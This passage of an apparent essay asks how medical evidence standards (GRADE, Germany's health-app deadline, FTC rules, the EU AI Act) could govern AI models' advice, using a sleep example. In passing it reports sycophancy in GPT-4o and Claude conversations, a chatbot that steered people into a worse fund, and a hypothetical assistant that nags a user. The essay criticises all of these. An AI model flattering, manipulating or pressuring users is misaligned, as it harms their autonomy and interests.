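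Panels can also loosen the exceptions when they restate them. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a Brazilian guideline on ventilating patients during surgery, allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence when, for example, a treatment has "clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost, or lack of safe alternatives". If minimal risk or low cost were enough, a panel could strongly recommend almost any harmless treatment, even one that doesn't work. In GRADE's list, low cost counts in an option's favour only when the alternative works about as well, and doing nothing usually costs less than even a cheap treatment.

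The wording of a recommendation probably affects what doctors do. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites research showing that health systems adopt the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its weak ones. Better evidence behind the strong ones may explain some of that difference.

Under GRADE, a panel can advise against a treatment that good trials have shown to be useless, even if it is harmless, because it still takes effort. GRADE does much less about advice that nobody has tested. A panel may keep suggesting an untested treatment for years, and GRADE doesn't require anyone to find out whether it works.

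### Germany's deadline for proof

Germany does set a deadline for proving that a health app benefits patients. Since 2020, its public health insurers have paid for listed apps that doctors prescribe. According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, a federal agency has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit. If the app is low-risk but its benefit is unproven, the agency can list it provisionally, and insurers pay for it while the maker gathers evidence. The agency is supposed to remove the app if the maker hasn't proved its benefit within 12 months, or 24 at most. Makers of higher-risk apps must have proof before their apps can be listed.

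| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Listed with proof of benefit from the start | 14 |
| Listed provisionally, later confirmed | 34 |
| Listed provisionally, still on trial | 10 |
| Listed provisionally, later removed | 16 |
| **Total** | **74** |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a final result, 68% passed, although the agency narrowed the approved use of about one in five of those. The other 32% had been available on prescription, but their makers never showed a benefit. Some may have helped people in ways that a small trial missed. Without the deadline, insurers would probably still be paying for these apps.

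The insurers want to abolish provisional listing. Makers set their own price in the first year, currently €544 on average, while the prices negotiated later average €227. Some makers have gone bankrupt owing insurers the difference, and lawsuits have kept some apps provisionally listed for more than 24 months. The insurers have a financial interest because they pay for the apps, and most of their complaints here are about price. Germany could keep the deadline for proving an app's benefit and pay less until the maker has proven it.

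A draft regulation from 2025 would also have makers report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. The GPT-4o update showed how misleading usage and satisfaction can be. Patients' reports of their own health are closer to what matters, but without a comparison group they can't show what the app contributed. Insurers and makers, who rarely agree about this scheme, both think the new reports would create paperwork without providing any useful information.

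The listing applies to software that its maker offers as a medical device. ChatGPT can advise millions of Germans about sleep or stress without having to meet the deadline, because nobody has asked an insurer to pay for it as a treatment.

### Advertising claims and manipulation

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on what would happen if the claim were false. The FTC generally expects randomised trials for claims about health benefits. In 2016, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle charges that it lacked evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at work and delayed mental decline. In 2024, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its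 output was as good as a human lawyer's.

Lumosity's games were much like useless advice, since they were harmless and people kept playing them. The FTC objected to the company's claims about the games, and the company could go on selling them. A developer who promises only quick answers makes no claim about users' lives and so needs no evidence about them. Requiring evidence for claims may even discourage developers from testing whether their products help users, because a company whose trial found no benefit will find it harder to advertise one later.

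Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act in November 2025, it left this ban unchanged.

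The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases of manipulation. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot steered people into the worse fund, but they lost only pennies. The same manipulation with a pension could well break the law. The Act also counts harm to groups, so small losses to millions of people might qualify, but it gives no method for adding them up. Advice that wastes an evening and changes nothing is legal even if the assistant manipulated people into following it.

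### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision has five core values, and two of them apply directly to advice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and honesty as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty. An assistant that presented untested career advice as proven would violate the honesty value.

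The new Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), and equally against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The email is a fairly easy case because most people know they may regret what they write in anger, but it is much harder to judge whether a man should leave a secure job.

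In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. It allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and it tells Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument.

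Neither document requires evidence that advice benefits the people who follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because OpenAI would otherwise be deciding moral questions for everyone. That is a sensible reason not to let a model override its users for their own good, but OpenAI could still measure how those users fare. Anthropic's constitution gives more weight to long-term wellbeing, but mostly leaves Claude to judge it during the conversation.

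Developers also struggle to make models follow existing rules. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's finding of sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

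### Four replies to a question about sleep

GRADE's logic is the easiest of these to apply to a single conversation. Suppose a woman has slept badly at least three nights a week for four months and asks an assistant what to do. It could reply in four ways:

- **List.** It sets out several options and what researchers know about each, without choosing.
- **Suggest.** It names the option it leans towards and says that many people in her position would reasonably choose another.
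- **Recommend.** It tells her that nearly everyone in her position should take this option, and why.
- **Urge.** It mentions only one option and reminds her every evening until she says she has done it.

How firm it may be depends on what it is advising. The certainty ratings below are rough.

| Advice | Certainty | If the advice is wrong | Firmest reply GRADE's logic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a full course of CBT for insomnia | Moderate | She loses some weeks of effort and can stop | Recommend |
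| Play white noise at night | Very low | She loses a little money and can stop | Suggest |
| Leave her night-shift job | Very low | She loses income and may not get the job back | List |
| Don't suddenly stop long-term sleeping pills | Low | She keeps taking them until she sees a doctor | Recommend |

Advice about the pills is one of GRADE's exceptions. Stopping some of them abruptly can cause seizures, so the assistant may speak firmly even though the evidence is weaker than it is for CBT.

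If she had slept badly for only two weeks, trials of CBT in people with long-term insomnia would be indirect evidence, so the assistant should only suggest CBT. If she drove a lorry, the stakes would be higher, because CBT courses usually restrict time in bed and can make people sleepier at first. The assistant should suggest that she talk to a doctor before starting.

Urging is wrong in every row, because a strong recommendation depends on what informed people would choose, and she isn't informed if she has heard of only one option. If she has decided on CBT and asks for a nightly reminder, the reminder helps her do what she chose. Nagging her about white noise goes well beyond the evidence, but neither American advertising law nor the EU's ban would normally stop it. OpenAI's rule on human agency probably would, if the model obeyed it.

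The American Academy of Sleep Medicine, which used GRADE for its 2021 guideline, strongly recommends the full course of CBT. It also makes a weak recommendation against relying on sleep hygiene alone (habits such as avoiding late coffee and keeping the bedroom dark). An assistant might give this sort of harmless, popular advice to everyone. The panel could recommend against relying on it only because researchers had tested it.

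Reversibility affects the balance of benefits and harms in GRADE, although it is not a separate step. Suppose a change has a 30% chance of working. If it works, she gains one point of wellbeing a week for a year. If it doesn't, she loses one point a week until she reverses it. If she can tell after two weeks and stop, the expected result is 0.3 × 52 − 0.7 × 2 = 14.2 points. If she can't reverse it for a year, the expected result is 0.3 × 52 − 0.7 × 52 = −20.8 points. The same poor evidence can therefore justify suggesting white noise, which she can turn off, but not suggesting that she resign, which she may not be able to undo.

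This works only if she can tell whether the change helped. Her sleep might have improved anyway, so she could credit a useless white-noise machine and keep using it for years. The assistant could suggest that she toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to use the machine that week, and write down how she sleeps. After a couple of months, she could compare a few weeks with the machine to a few weeks without it.
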